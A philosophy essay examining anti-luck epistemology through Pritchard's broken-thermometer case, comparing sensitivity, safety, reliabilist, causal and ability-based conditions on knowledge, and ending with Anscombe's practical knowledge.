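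Pritchard uses his case of the broken thermometer to argue that no test about what would have happened is enough. In the full version, the thermometer's reading varies randomly within a range, but Temp, who relies on it, has no reason to suspect a fault. The hidden helper controls the thermostat and makes the room's temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks, so every belief Temp forms this way is true.

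Pritchard finds it intuitive that Temp cannot know the temperature by consulting a broken thermometer, even one that is always right. He adds that it makes no difference whether Temp could give good reasons for trusting it.

Temp's helper responds to the thermometer, whereas Ana's friend responded to her belief. A case in Pritchard's (2012) *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* is closer to Ana's. René forms his beliefs about tomorrow's weather by flipping a coin, because someone he trusts lied to him that this is the best method. A demon who wants René to be right makes the weather match whatever he believes. Pritchard denies that René knows what the weather will be, even though he cannot be wrong about it.

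### Three conditions

The relevant tests are all conditionals about what would have happened. In the formulas, B(*p*) means that the person believes *p*, ¬*p* means "not *p*", and *p* □→ *q* means "if *p* were true, *q* would be true".

- Sensitivity: if *p* had been false, the person would not have believed *p*. ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*)
- Nozick's further condition: if *p* were true, the person would believe *p*. *p* □→ B(*p*)
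- Safety: the belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false. In Ernest Sosa's version, if the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. B(*p*) □→ *p*

Nozick (1981) made sensitivity and the further condition the core of his theory of knowledge. He worried that the links between a fact and a belief could produce the belief "without the fact that p being at the other end". Philosophers usually test such conditionals by considering the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) that are most like the actual world.

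They also hold fixed the method the person used to form the belief. Nozick did this because of the case of a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, so she would believe it anyway. She still knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking at him would not have led her to think so if he had been ill.

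A belief can be safe without being sensitive, even though each condition is the contrapositive of the other. The two conditions are equivalent when stated without "would", but adding "would" breaks the equivalence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, because he stayed away only to avoid her.

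### If the room had been colder

Suppose the thermometer shows 20, the room is at 20, and Temp believes the room is at 20. His belief is sensitive if he would not have held it had the room been at a different temperature. Whether he would have held it depends on why the temperature was different.

If the room had not been at 20 degrees, the thermometer might have shown 17 and the helper might have set the room to match. Temp would then have believed that it was 17 degrees, which would make his actual belief sensitive. Or the thermometer might still have shown 20, but the helper might have turned the wrong dial and left the room at 17. Temp would then still have believed that it was 20 degrees, so his belief would be insensitive.

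Pritchard claims that Temp will satisfy any formulation of the anti-luck condition, the part of a theory of knowledge meant to exclude lucky true beliefs. He applies this to sensitivity in a note, writing that if what Temp believed had not been the case, the helper would have altered the thermostat to make his belief true, so Temp would not have believed anything false.

This argument is weak as it stands. If the room had been at 17 while the thermometer showed 20, the helper would have warmed the room to 20. That shows that the room would not have stayed at 17, but not that Temp would have stopped believing it was at 20, as sensitivity requires. The argument works only if the room was colder because the thermometer showed a lower temperature.

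Pritchard could reply that this is the more natural thing to imagine. The reading is random, so it could have been 17 with little else different, while a dependable helper would turn the wrong dial only if something unusual happened. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers usually evaluate these conditionals by holding history fixed, rather than by looking for the least unusual explanation. The thermometer already shows 20 when the helper sets the room's temperature, so it should still show 20 in the imagined situation. The usual rule forbids *backtracking*, which means reasoning from a supposed change to a difference in its earlier causes.

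Nozick's theory needs the usual rule against backtracking. Adams (2017) writes that on tracking theories, such as Nozick's, a belief must depend in an appropriate way on the fact that accounts for its truth. If backtracking is allowed, Temp's belief counts as sensitive even though it does not depend on the room's temperature. The belief and the temperature change together because both depend on the reading. To test a thermometer, one would cool the room and see whether the reading fell. In Temp's case, the helper would have to stop adjusting the temperature during the test, and the reading would keep fluctuating as before.

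So Pritchard's claim is too strong. Temp's belief is not sensitive on the reading of the conditional that gives Nozick's theory its point. René's belief is not sensitive either, since he would have believed the same thing about tomorrow's weather if the demon had later forgotten to arrange it.

The usual sensitivity rule also denies knowledge to people who have it. Pritchard borrows an example from Sosa in which Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise flat and, a few minutes later, believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed. Ernie seems to know where his rubbish is, but he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Like Temp, he relies on something that comes before the fact and that a late mishap would not have changed.

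Some defenders of sensitivity allow backtracking to save this kind of knowledge. According to Melchior (2021), some inductive beliefs are sensitive and others are not, with or without backtracking. If backtracking makes Ernie's belief sensitive, it does the same for Temp's, and neither way of evaluating the conditional counts only Ernie's belief as sensitive.

Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *La problemática de la epistemología anti-suerte*, also argues against blaming the order of events alone, since people often use causes as evidence for their effects. Someone can find out that water is boiling by measuring its temperature, even though the heat causes the boiling. Temp likewise relies on the thermometer reading, which is a cause of the room's temperature. If he doesn't know the temperature, it can't be merely because the reading came first.

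Ana's case differs from Temp's if her friend would have told her the real hours had the owner refused to change them. She would then have given up her belief if the café had not been going to open at eight. Any optimizer that informs people whenever world-shaping fails could produce the same result. Without backtracking, this counts as sensitivity only if we let her method change from relying on her leaflet to relying on her friend. If we hold the method fixed, as in the grandmother's case, she would still have believed that the café opened at eight.

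Nozick's further condition does not exclude Temp. On Lewis's account, Temp meets it trivially, because the room is at 20 and he believes that it is. Nozick disagreed with Lewis and wanted the belief to be present in nearby situations where *p* is true as well. But as long as the helper is dependable, the thermometer shows 20 in every nearby situation where Temp looks at it and the room is at 20, so he believes in all of them that the room is at 20.

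### A helper who might fall asleep

To test for safety, we look at nearby situations in which Temp forms a belief in the same way and check whether he could easily have been wrong. The thermometer shows 20 in some of them and 19 or 23 in others. Pritchard counts them all, including those in which Temp forms a different belief. Otherwise, a man who got 156 from a broken calculator would have a safe belief that 12 times 13 is 156, because that can't be false. The calculator could easily have given him another number, and he would have believed that too.

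In every nearby situation the helper has matched the room to the thermometer, so Temp is right every time. His belief is therefore safe on all the main versions of the safety condition. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false beliefs in close possible worlds, while Pritchard allows a few, provided they are not in the closest ones.

Now suppose the helper has been up all night. He stays awake while Temp looks at the thermometer, but he could easily have nodded off and left the room at 17. Temp forms his belief exactly as before, and it is still true, but it is no longer safe. It isn't sensitive even with backtracking, because a sleeping helper is now at least as near a possibility as a different reading. It also fails Nozick's further condition. If the helper dozed off after setting the room to 20, the thermometer reading might drift to 21 while the room stayed at 20, and Temp would then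 believe the room was at 21.

For Pritchard, a belief's safety depends on how little would have to change for it to be false, not on how probable an error is. He compares two people with losing tickets in a lottery with odds of a million to one. One infers from the odds that she has lost, and the other reads the result in a reliable newspaper. A misprint may be more likely than a win, but only the newspaper reader seems to know that she has lost. The first woman would be wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, while a misprint would have to get past several careful people. Suppose, then, that Temp's helper would have taken the day off if his own lottery ticket had won. Temp's belief would be unsafe, even though it was almost certain to be true.

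Safety therefore explains what is wrong when the helper is drowsy. But if the helper drank a strong cup of coffee, Temp's belief would become safe, even though nothing about Temp or the thermometer had changed. It is hard to believe that Temp would know the temperature because the helper drank coffee.

A defender of safety might answer that whether a person knows something often depends on his surroundings. In a case Alvin Goldman made famous, Barney looks at a real barn in an area full of barn façades that he could not have told apart from it. Pritchard and many others deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. If someone took the façades away, he would know, although nothing about him had changed. But Barney was looking at the barn all along, and removing the façades only removes a danger. Waking the helper also removes a danger, but Temp is still looking at a thermometer that doesn't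 respond to the room.

Even so, safety captures something that people want. Pritchard imagines a man who wrongly thinks he is clairvoyant. His powerful wife wants him to go on thinking so, and she can fix any horse race. Someone who knew about her could rely on the man's tip for tomorrow's race, even though it doesn't come from any ability of his. Ana's friend has spoken to the owner, so he could likewise safely send a stranger to Ana to ask when the café opens.

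### Goldman's benevolent demon

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observes that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often lead to error, while good ways, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, usually lead to the truth. On his theory, now known as *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Reasoning and memory start from other beliefs, so they need to be reliable only when those beliefs are true, but those beliefs must themselves be justified.

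Goldman counts only what happens inside the believer as part of the belief-forming process. Temp's process is seeing a thermometer and believing it, and the helper is part of the environment in which that process succeeds. How reliable the process is depends on how broadly someone describes it. Believing thermometers is generally reliable, but believing broken ones is reliable only in this room. Goldman admits he can't say exactly how broad the description should be, but thinks people ordinarily use broad ones.

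If so, Temp's belief is justified. This fits Goldman's view, since he says that a justified true belief may still not be knowledge, for the reasons Gettier's cases brought out. Roddy, likewise, was justified in believing that there was a sheep in the field but did not know it.

A harder problem for Goldman comes from his own paper. Before giving his theory, he rejects the idea that a belief is justified whenever holding it guarantees its truth. He imagines a person who, whenever he believes something will be true of him a split second later, makes it true by believing it. Goldman sees no need to call such beliefs justified, because the guarantee might be "wholly fortuitous", but a process that always makes its own beliefs true is perfectly reliable.

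Goldman discusses a case in which someone else makes the beliefs true. In another possible world, a benevolent demon usually makes beliefs formed by wishful thinking come true. A bride there believes that her wedding day will be dry, only because she wants it to be, and the demon keeps the rain away. If the demon is dependable, she does as well as Temp on the earlier tests. Wishful thinking is reliable in her world, so Goldman's theory seems to imply that her belief is justified. He considers several replies and is unsure which is best.

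One response is to accept that wishful thinking justifies beliefs in a world where wishes come true. Goldman notes that if people there had noticed that wishes come true, and reasoned from that record, their beliefs would be justified in the ordinary way. The difficult case is a bride who believes what she hopes without having noticed this pattern.

If her belief is justified, then an optimizer that reliably fitted the world to people's wishful beliefs would make those beliefs justified too, even though it gave nobody a reason to hold them. Later in the paper, Goldman limits this by adding that a belief is not justified if the person could and should have used another reliable process that would have led him to drop it. That condition would exclude the belief of the man who is convinced he is ill although his tests are clear, because he ignores evidence he already has, but it would not exclude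 the belief of a bride who has seen no forecast.

Goldman also suggests measuring reliability only in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody purposely arranges the world to agree or conflict with people's beliefs. Wishful thinking is unreliable there, so the bride's belief is unjustified, while trusting thermometers is reliable, so Temp's belief is still justified.

This restriction deals with the demon, but a general theory would need to draw the line elsewhere. If a wiring fault connected Temp's broken thermometer to the heating, the room's temperature would follow the reading without anybody intending it. Merton's depositors ruined the bank without trying to make their belief true. Neither case involves a purposeful arrangement, so the restriction would not apply. Yet it would exclude some ordinary ways of finding things out. A café owner who opens at nine because customers have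 read nine on his sign is purposely making the world agree with their beliefs, and signs would be a poor guide to opening hours if nobody did this.

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes a related choice between measuring reliability in situations near the believer's and measuring it in situations that are normal for the process. Wishful thinking is reliable in situations near the bride's but presumably not under normal conditions, though this second verdict requires explaining why a demon who has always been there is not part of what is normal in her world.

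Another of Goldman's replies is to judge a process by whether it is reliable in our world, wherever the believer lives. Wishful thinking is unreliable here, so it doesn't justify the bride's belief in her world. Goldman also raises an objection to this reply, which he credits to the philosopher Mark Kaplan. Perhaps a demon in our own world has been lazy until now and is about to start making our wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then have a very good record here in the long run, and the reply would count it as a source of justified beliefs. This objection is decisive for present purposes, because an optimizer that people built would operate in our world.

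Goldman ends by explaining instead why people call a belief unjustified. They do so when they *think* the process behind it is unreliable, whether or not it is. On this view, the demon's success doesn't matter, because we believe wishful thinking is a bad way to find things out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he later developed this into a theory that people judge beliefs by mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. This plausibly explains why people object to the bride's belief, but it doesn't show whether they are right. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with Temp's belief, since reading a thermometer is surely on everybody's approved list.

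### What a perfect match leaves out

Pritchard concludes from Temp that a condition like safety ensures that belief and fact match across a range of possible cases, but not that they match for the right reason. He thinks no reformulation could make it do so.

A simple comparison supports his view. If we listed what Temp would believe and what the temperature would be in each nearby situation, the pairs would match: 19 and 19, 20 and 20, 23 and 23. Someone with a working thermometer would produce the same pairs. As with Anscombe's shopping list and the detective's notes, nobody could tell from the pairs alone whether the belief had followed the temperature or the reverse.

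Wajnerman Paz tries to defend the idea that a well-stated anti-luck condition is enough. He thinks Temp is a poor counterexample, partly because people often use causes as evidence, and partly because even good eyesight depends on outside help, such as light, and people who learn from testimony depend on somebody else's mind. He finds Goldman's demon more troubling because it makes beliefs true regardless of how people formed them. He calls the result "providential" safety. He argues that knowledge requires a belief to be safe *because of* the basis on which the person holds it.

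That would exclude the bride, who would have been right whether she had wished, guessed or flipped a coin. But it would exclude her only because Wajnerman Paz's words "because of" add a requirement about why the belief is true in the nearby cases. Pritchard says that matching alone cannot supply this.

Temp fails sensitivity when we hold the reading fixed, but we have to know that the temperature depends on the reading before we decide to do that. Our choice of cases therefore already assumes the direction of dependence, and the resulting test still can't separate Temp from Ernie. Pritchard keeps safety and adds a separate condition, that a person's true belief must come from their own cognitive ability.

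| Case | Sensitive? | Meets Nozick's further condition? | Safe? | Reliable process? | Intuitively knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermometer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temp, dependable helper | Only with backtracking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temp, drowsy helper | No | No | No | Yes, if described broadly | No |
| Bride, dependable demon | Only with backtracking | Yes | Yes | In her world, not in ours | Probably not |
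| Ernie's rubbish | Not on the usual rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

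## Deviant causal routes to truth and the requirement of ability

Temp and a man whose thermometer works are both right about the temperature in every nearby situation. If they are equally reliable, perhaps they differ in how they come to be right. The same problem arises outside the theory of knowledge, since an action or an experience can have the right causes and still come about in the wrong way.

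### Right causes, wrong route

The standard example for action comes from Donald Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The climber's wish and belief have caused what he wished for, but he never decided to let go and didn't drop the man intentionally.

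Davidson thought that people act intentionally when their wants and beliefs cause what they do. The climber's case shows that the wants and beliefs must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Philosophers call a chain like the climber's a *deviant causal route*. It produces the right result, but because of how the result came about, it doesn't count as an intentional action or, in other cases, as perception or knowledge.

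David Lewis discussed the parallel problem for perception in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980). A man may fail to see the scene before his eyes even if it causes him to have a matching visual experience. Suppose the scene consists mostly of a wizard casting a spell. The spell makes the man hallucinate at random, and by chance he hallucinates a wizard casting a spell.

Lewis answered that seeing requires a person's experience to depend on the scene across a wide range of cases, so that a different scene would have produced a different, matching experience. The man's experience under the spell does not depend on the scene in this way, because he would have hallucinated at random whatever the wizard had been wearing. Lewis did not mind how the dependence worked. Someone with an artificial eye can see, however oddly the eye is engineered, as long as her experience varies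 with what is in front of her.

The same problem arises for skilled performances. Ward (2023), in *Extending Credit*, describes an archer whose arrow hits the target after one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back. The archer deserves no credit for the hit. Ward reports that some philosophers regard Gettier cases as another kind of deviant route and conclude that metaphysicians, not epistemologists, should explain deviance. He tries to explain it himself, for action, perception and knowledge together. Leaving the explanation to metaphysicians would not settle Ana's case, at least, because the dispute is over whether her route to the truth is deviant.

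Ana's case is also stranger than these. The climber's thoughts affect the world, as they should in an action, and the wizard affects the man's experience, as a scene should in perception. Ana's belief affects the café's hours, as one would expect in an action, but the question is whether she has knowledge.

### Goldman's causal theory

Twelve years before he proposed that justified beliefs come from reliable processes, Goldman argued in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) that someone knows a fact when that fact is causally connected, "in an 'appropriate' way", with her believing it. On this theory, Roddy doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field, because the hidden sheep does nothing to cause his belief.

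Goldman described two ways a belief can be connected to a fact. In the simpler one, the fact causes the belief, as when someone sees a vase and believes that it is there. In the other, the fact and the belief share a cause. For example, a man decides to go into town tomorrow and tells his friend, so his decision causes both his trip and his friend's belief that he will go.

When a belief causes the fact, as Ana's does, the simpler pattern is reversed. That alone doesn't exclude her, since a chain from the belief to the fact is still a causal connection. She also seems to fit the shared-cause pattern, because her leaflet caused her belief and, through that belief and her friend, the café's new hours. Temp fits it better. The thermometer's reading causes him to believe that the room is at 20 degrees, and it also causes the helper to bring the room to 20.

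So the theory depends on which connections are appropriate. Goldman allowed perception, memory, and causal chains that the believer has correctly worked out by inference. He illustrated the last requirement with a man who finds solidified lava in the countryside and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. It did erupt, but someone later removed all the lava. Someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, then scattered new lava to make it look as if there had been one. The man's conclusion is true, but he is wrong about how the lava got there, and he doesn't know that the mountain erupted.

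Temp makes the same sort of mistake if he reasons from the reading to the temperature. He supposes that the warmth of the room produced the reading, but the causation ran the other way. Goldman required people to work out only the important links in the causal chain, but the order of these two is surely important.

This is a good diagnosis, but it may require too much, since a child can learn the temperature from a thermometer without any idea of what makes the reading change. The theory is also too permissive. Barney's barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, so the theory counts the belief as knowledge. Goldman later used the case of the barn façades to argue that knowledge requires more than the right causes.

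### Being right because of an ability

The word "appropriate" matters most in a case that Pritchard adapts from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man Pritchard calls Alvin has a kind of brain lesion that makes anyone who has it believe that he has a brain lesion. Alvin's belief that he has one is therefore true, though he has seen no scan and noticed no symptoms.

The lesion causes Alvin's belief that he has one, and he would not have had the belief without it. The belief is also safe, because a belief caused by the lesion can't be wrong about whether there is one. Yet hardly anyone would say that Alvin knows he has a lesion. So neither being explained by the fact nor being true in all the nearby cases is enough to make a belief knowledge.

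Pritchard's explanation is that Alvin is right in spite of his cognitive abilities, not because of them. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, makes a similar point about a man with an implanted thermometer that gives him only correct beliefs about the temperature. This man no more exercises an ability to find out the temperature than he would exercise an "ability" to be struck by lightning if a demon struck him every 25 December.

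Pritchard takes a cognitive ability to be a disposition to form beliefs, because people keep their abilities while they aren't using them. At a minimum, the disposition must be reliable and fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Alvin's lesion is reliable on its one subject, but it operates independently of everything else he thinks or notices.

The *ability condition*, the requirement that knowledge come from ability, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires a person's belief to be true and to be the product of her cognitive abilities. The strong form requires the belief to be true *because of* those abilities, so that they are the main explanation of why she is right. Roddy's belief satisfies only the weak form. He formed it using his good eyesight, but it is true because a sheep happened to be standing out of sight.

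Both forms exclude Alvin, who used no ability. The strong form also excludes Temp, since the helper is the main reason Temp's belief is true. Pritchard thinks the weak form excludes Temp too, but this is doubtful. Temp reads the thermometer carefully and believes what it shows, and his belief is true. If Roddy's eyesight satisfies the weak form, Temp's skill at reading thermometers should as well.

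Pritchard argues that the strong form gives the wrong answer in two other cases. Barney sees a real barn, so his eyesight seems to explain why he is right, although many philosophers deny that he knows. Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. He knows the area and directs her correctly. Most philosophers would say that she now knows the way, but she is right mainly because of his knowledge of the city, not any ability of hers. Changing the condition to handle one case would make the other harder, since excluding Barney requires a stricter condition and including Jenny requires a looser one.

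Someone could reply that Barney's ability to recognize barns doesn't extend to places full of façades. Pritchard answers with a pianist playing in a room surrounded by water, whose walls might give way at any moment. Although she could easily have been underwater, where nobody can play properly, she is showing the same ability as on any other day. Likewise, Barney is using his usual ability to recognize a real barn, although he could easily have been looking at a façade.

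### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa explains "because of" differently. He compares believing to shooting an arrow. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it is skilful, and *apt* if it hits the target because it is skilful. On his view, knowledge is apt belief, with truth as the target.

Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, sets out what Sosa means by competence. An archer needs the basic skill, which includes good eyesight and coordination. She must also be awake and sober enough to use it, and her surroundings must be suitable, with enough light and no strong wind. If a gale blows her well-shot arrow off course and a helper with a wind machine blows it back onto the target, the shot is skilful and successful, but it isn't apt, because the winds are not normal.

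On this account, Temp's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, like the arrow that the wind machine saved. He has the skill to read thermometers and is in a fit state to use it, but that skill leads to the truth only when the thermometer is working. Alvin's belief is accurate but not even adroit, because he used no skill in forming it.

This account handles Jenny's case well, since people have a competence for learning from others, and conditions are suitable for using it when the speaker is honest and informed. Barney's case remains a problem. Sosa says that Barney has a basic sort of knowledge but lacks a higher, reflective sort, which requires being right that one is right. Kelp objects with the case of a small child who looks at a red canvas in a row where all the others are white but lit to look red. Even if no small child has reflective knowledge, this child seems to lack something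 that a child looking at ordinary red canvases has. Kelp therefore defines knowledge as belief that is both safe and apt.

### Does Pritchard's theory exclude Temp?

Pritchard's own theory also combines two conditions. A person knows something if her belief is safe and she is right *to a significant degree* because of her cognitive abilities. Barney fails the first condition. The second is meant to exclude Alvin and Temp but not Jenny, whose abilities contribute enough to her success even though they are not the main explanation of it.

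Pritchard thinks this double structure makes sense given what the concept of knowledge is for. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that people developed it to pick out good informants. Pritchard points out that a "reliable" informant may be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose word is safe to act on, and that an informant can meet one description without meeting the other. This explains why people might care about both conditions, but it doesn't help to show that Temp lacks knowledge, since his word is safe to act on.

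Kelp argues that the theory counts Temp, the man with the broken thermometer, as knowing the temperature. Pritchard gives Jenny some credit because she asks a person rather than a lamp-post or a dog, avoids anyone who is obviously a tourist, and would not believe plainly absurd directions. But Temp can be just as sensible. He consults a thermometer rather than a lamp-post, would have ignored one labelled "out of order", and would not have believed a reading of minus twenty. So the theory can deny that Temp knows the temperature only if it also denies that Jenny knows the way.

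Pritchard has a possible reply in a later paper, *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat*, which says that the *safety* of a person's belief must be significantly attributable to her abilities. Jenny's good sense helps keep her from error, because a less sensible visitor might have asked a tourist and got lost. Temp's good sense doesn't help him in this way. If the thermometer showed an implausible 40 degrees, the helper would heat the room to 40, and Temp would go wrong only if he was sensible enough to doubt the reading.

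But good sense may not protect Jenny either. Pritchard accepts that in a friendly environment, the surroundings are the main protection against error. If every passer-by in town were honest and knew the streets, Jenny could have asked anyone. Her caution would then make no difference, but she would surely still know the way. She would again be like Temp, because both would be safe thanks to other people.

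Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with Kelp that Pritchard's theory should grant Temp knowledge, and finds weaknesses in three arguments Pritchard gives for denying it. If Pritchard still wants to deny that Temp knows, Hudson recommends adding a "true description" requirement, while admitting that it is controversial. This recommendation is meant to help Pritchard, but it implies that his ability and safety conditions, as he states them, do not exclude the case that led him to combine them.

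Pritchard added an ability condition to secure the right "direction of fit" between belief and fact, by which he means the direction of explanation. In *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues that the ability condition doesn't guarantee it either, and calls this failure the *direction of fit problem*. Pritchard's condition measures *how much* a person's abilities contribute to her being right, not which way the explanation runs. Even if Temp were twice as careful, the temperature would still depend on the reading.

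Pritchard's best answer is probably that a belief must come from the *relevant* abilities, a word he uses without much comment. To know the temperature, Temp needs an ability to tell the temperature. He can read a dial, but on a broken thermometer that tells him only what the dial shows. Asking a well-informed local is a way of finding out where the streets lead, so this answer doesn't rule out that Jenny knows. It also fits the example of the pianist. Barney is like a pianist who could easily have been underwater, while Temp is like one who is already underwater, with someone else making sure that the right notes come out.

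This would also deal with Kelp's dilemma, but it changes what the ability condition does. Temp now fails because reading a dial is an ability to tell the temperature only when the dial responds to the temperature. The direction of explanation has become part of the description of the ability, and Temp's failure no longer depends on how much credit he deserves.

Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, keeps the ability condition but revises the other half of his theory, replacing luck with risk. He does this partly so that a cautious person who could easily have formed no belief at all doesn't count as lucky. Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that the same sort of case that led him to add the ability condition also defeats the finished theory, and that moving from luck to risk doesn't help. They are mainly concerned with truths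 that could not have been false, such as those of arithmetic, where no helper needs to change anything.

### One condition or two

In *Against Mixed Epistemology*, Milburn (2015) argues that combining safety with ability was a mistake from the start, because both conditions express the same idea, that knowledge must come from a reliable source. He argues that a case that is a problem for one condition is therefore a problem for the other.

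Milburn begins with Barney, whom safety is supposed to exclude from knowing. Whether Barney could easily have been wrong depends on how one describes his method. He could not have gone wrong if the method is "seeing that there is a barn", because nobody can see that there is a barn when there isn't one, but he could easily have gone wrong if it is "believing that there is a barn when it looks that way". On the second description, though, safety also excludes a Barney who seems to know. Milburn imagines a villain who has built a machine to replace all but one of a county's barns with façades at the push of a button. The villain pushes it as Barney drives up, but the machine, which almost never fails, does nothing, so Barney looks at an ordinary barn in a county full of them. Milburn thinks Barney obviously knows that it is a barn, though he came very close to being fooled.

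Milburn argues that Temp's abilities do have something to do with his being right. Temp would have been wrong if he couldn't read the instrument, or if he had been mad enough to believe that the temperature was anything except what it showed. Nor does it help to say, with Sosa and Kelp, that his success doesn't manifest a competence, because Temp has a disposition to be right about the temperature in exactly the conditions of this case, including the helper. That disposition fits well with the rest of his thinking, by tests that Milburn takes from the philosopher John Greco. It gives Temp many different beliefs, which connect with his other beliefs, and he would drop them if he had evidence that the instrument was broken.

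This argument proves too much. René, who predicts the weather by flipping a coin while a demon makes his predictions come true, also has a disposition to be right in exactly those conditions. He could be just as ready to stop if he learned that the coin was useless. If his disposition is an ability to predict the weather, then anyone can have any ability just by having a helper who makes them succeed. Milburn has shown that being reliable and fitting in with one's other thinking are not enough for an ability. A better account of ability might still exclude Temp.

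Milburn doesn't conclude that Temp knows. He suggests that what counts as reliable depends on the needs of whoever is asking. People who want to find out temperatures will naturally describe Temp as relying on a broken instrument, and will treat it as a close possibility that nobody is adjusting the room. By this standard, Temp's belief is neither safe nor the product of a real ability, and the safety condition and the ability condition can each rule out knowledge on their own.

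In *Purifying Impure Virtue Epistemology*, Broncano-Berrocal also wants to do without a separate safety condition, but by developing the idea of cognitive ability. Both proposals need to justify calling Temp's method bad without simply assuming that he lacks knowledge.

### Repairing the thermometer

A small change to the story suggests where to look for that reason. Suppose Temp has two admirers who want him to be right about the temperature. The first is the hidden helper, who adjusts the heating. The second secretly repairs the thermometer. On Monday morning the room is at 20 degrees, the thermometer shows 20, and Temp looks at it and believes that the room is at 20 degrees. Temp knows the temperature if he is right because of the second admirer's repair, but not if he is right because the first admirer adjusted the heating.

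Temp reads the dial with the same care in both versions and is equally unaware that anyone has helped him. He also owes his success to somebody else in both, since in the second he would have been relying on a broken instrument without the repair. So the problem with the first version isn't that Temp deserves too little of the credit. Any account that counts the helper's possible absence against him in the first version also has to explain why the repairer's possible absence doesn't count against him in the second.

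The repairer changes the connection between the thermometer and the room. Once the thermometer works, a colder room would produce a lower reading, and Temp would believe that the room was colder. He can now find out the temperature by using his skill at reading a dial. But the repair has to come before he looks. If he read the broken thermometer on Sunday and happened to be right, a repair that night would not turn his belief into knowledge, although he could gain knowledge by looking again.

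Ana's friend could have done the same for her by replacing the old leaflet on her table with an up-to-date one. She would have read it and known when the café opens, without finding out that he had been there. He would have informed her, even though he told her nothing himself.

Kelp's version of the thermometer case falls between the cases of the two admirers. The helper makes the reading match the room, rather than making the room match the reading as in Pritchard's story. Kelp's intuition is that the man doesn't know the temperature in this version either, and Sosa's account supports him if suitable surroundings must include a working thermometer. But it is much less clear that this man is ignorant. People can still learn the time from a town clock with a broken mechanism if a keeper moves its hands every minute to match his watch. If Lewis was right that odd engineering doesn't prevent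 sight, the helper in the next room shouldn't prevent the man from learning the temperature, since the dial still responds to the room, with the helper as part of the thermometer.

If that is correct, Temp's problem is that the temperature depends on the reading, not that his instrument is broken or that someone is secretly involved. But knowledge can't just require that the belief depend on the fact, because Alvin's belief does and he knows nothing about his lesion. The fact doesn't have to come first, either. Ernie's dropping his rubbish down the chute explains both why it is in the basement and why he believes it is there. The thermometer reading likewise explains both the temperature and Temp's belief about it, which is why tests about what would have happened have such trouble distinguishing Ernie from Temp.

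Ernie, though, is right about how things are connected. He expects the rubbish to be in the basement because things dropped down the chute end up there, and that is why it is there. Temp relies on thermometers responding to the temperature, but this one doesn't. He is right because of a connection he isn't relying on and has never thought of. This suggests a condition that draws on both Goldman's causal theory and ability: *a person's belief must match the fact through the connection her way of forming the belief relies on*. Alvin fails because he isn't relying on anything. Ana fails because people who trust leaflets rely on cafés to print the hours they keep, whereas her café is keeping the hours printed in an old leaflet.

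"Relies", as the condition uses it, can't require a theory of how the thing relied on works. A child who reads a thermometer relies on its responding to the room's temperature, although she has never thought about how it works. It may be enough that the practice of reading thermometers gives people true beliefs because thermometers respond to temperature. This leaves it somewhat vague which practice a person is following, but so does every account that has to describe a method or an ability.

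However, it does not require the belief to follow the fact. A man who knew about the first admirer could look at the same broken thermometer and count on the admirer to bring the room to whatever temperature it showed. He would then be right for the reason he expected.

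## When a belief that was made true is knowledge

If a man who counts on the helper can know the temperature, then people can sometimes know a fact that somebody produced to match a reading, a statement or a belief. People also know a good deal about what they themselves are going to do, and there the fact always comes second. This counts against the view that the whole trouble in Temp's case and Ana's is that the fact came second. It also counts against the idea that all knowledge has the same direction of fit, which Broncano-Berrocal seems to imply in writing of "the appropriate direction of fit that known beliefs have".

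### Knowing what one is going to do

Ana decides tonight to have breakfast at the café at eight tomorrow. If someone asks where she will be at eight, she can answer without studying her past habits. Her decision seems to be enough basis for her answer.

Anscombe thought that modern philosophers could not explain such answers because they assumed that the facts come first and knowledge copies them. She argued that people also have *practical knowledge*, an agent's knowledge of what she is doing or will do, which she has through her intention rather than observation. Anscombe called it "the cause of what it understands".

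Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who needed it to explain how God knows the world. If knowledge always came from the thing known, God would have to get his knowledge of creation from creation itself. In *Whether the knowledge of God is the cause of things?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas answers that God's knowledge is to created things what a craftsman's knowledge is to the things he makes. He adds that the same knowledge can serve opposite ends, so it produces nothing unless the knower also wills one of them.

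Aquinas illustrates this with a house. The builder's knowledge comes before the house, while a visitor gets his from the house once it is built. Both may know that it has four rooms. If it turned out to have three, the builder would have built it wrongly, but the visitor would have to change his mind.

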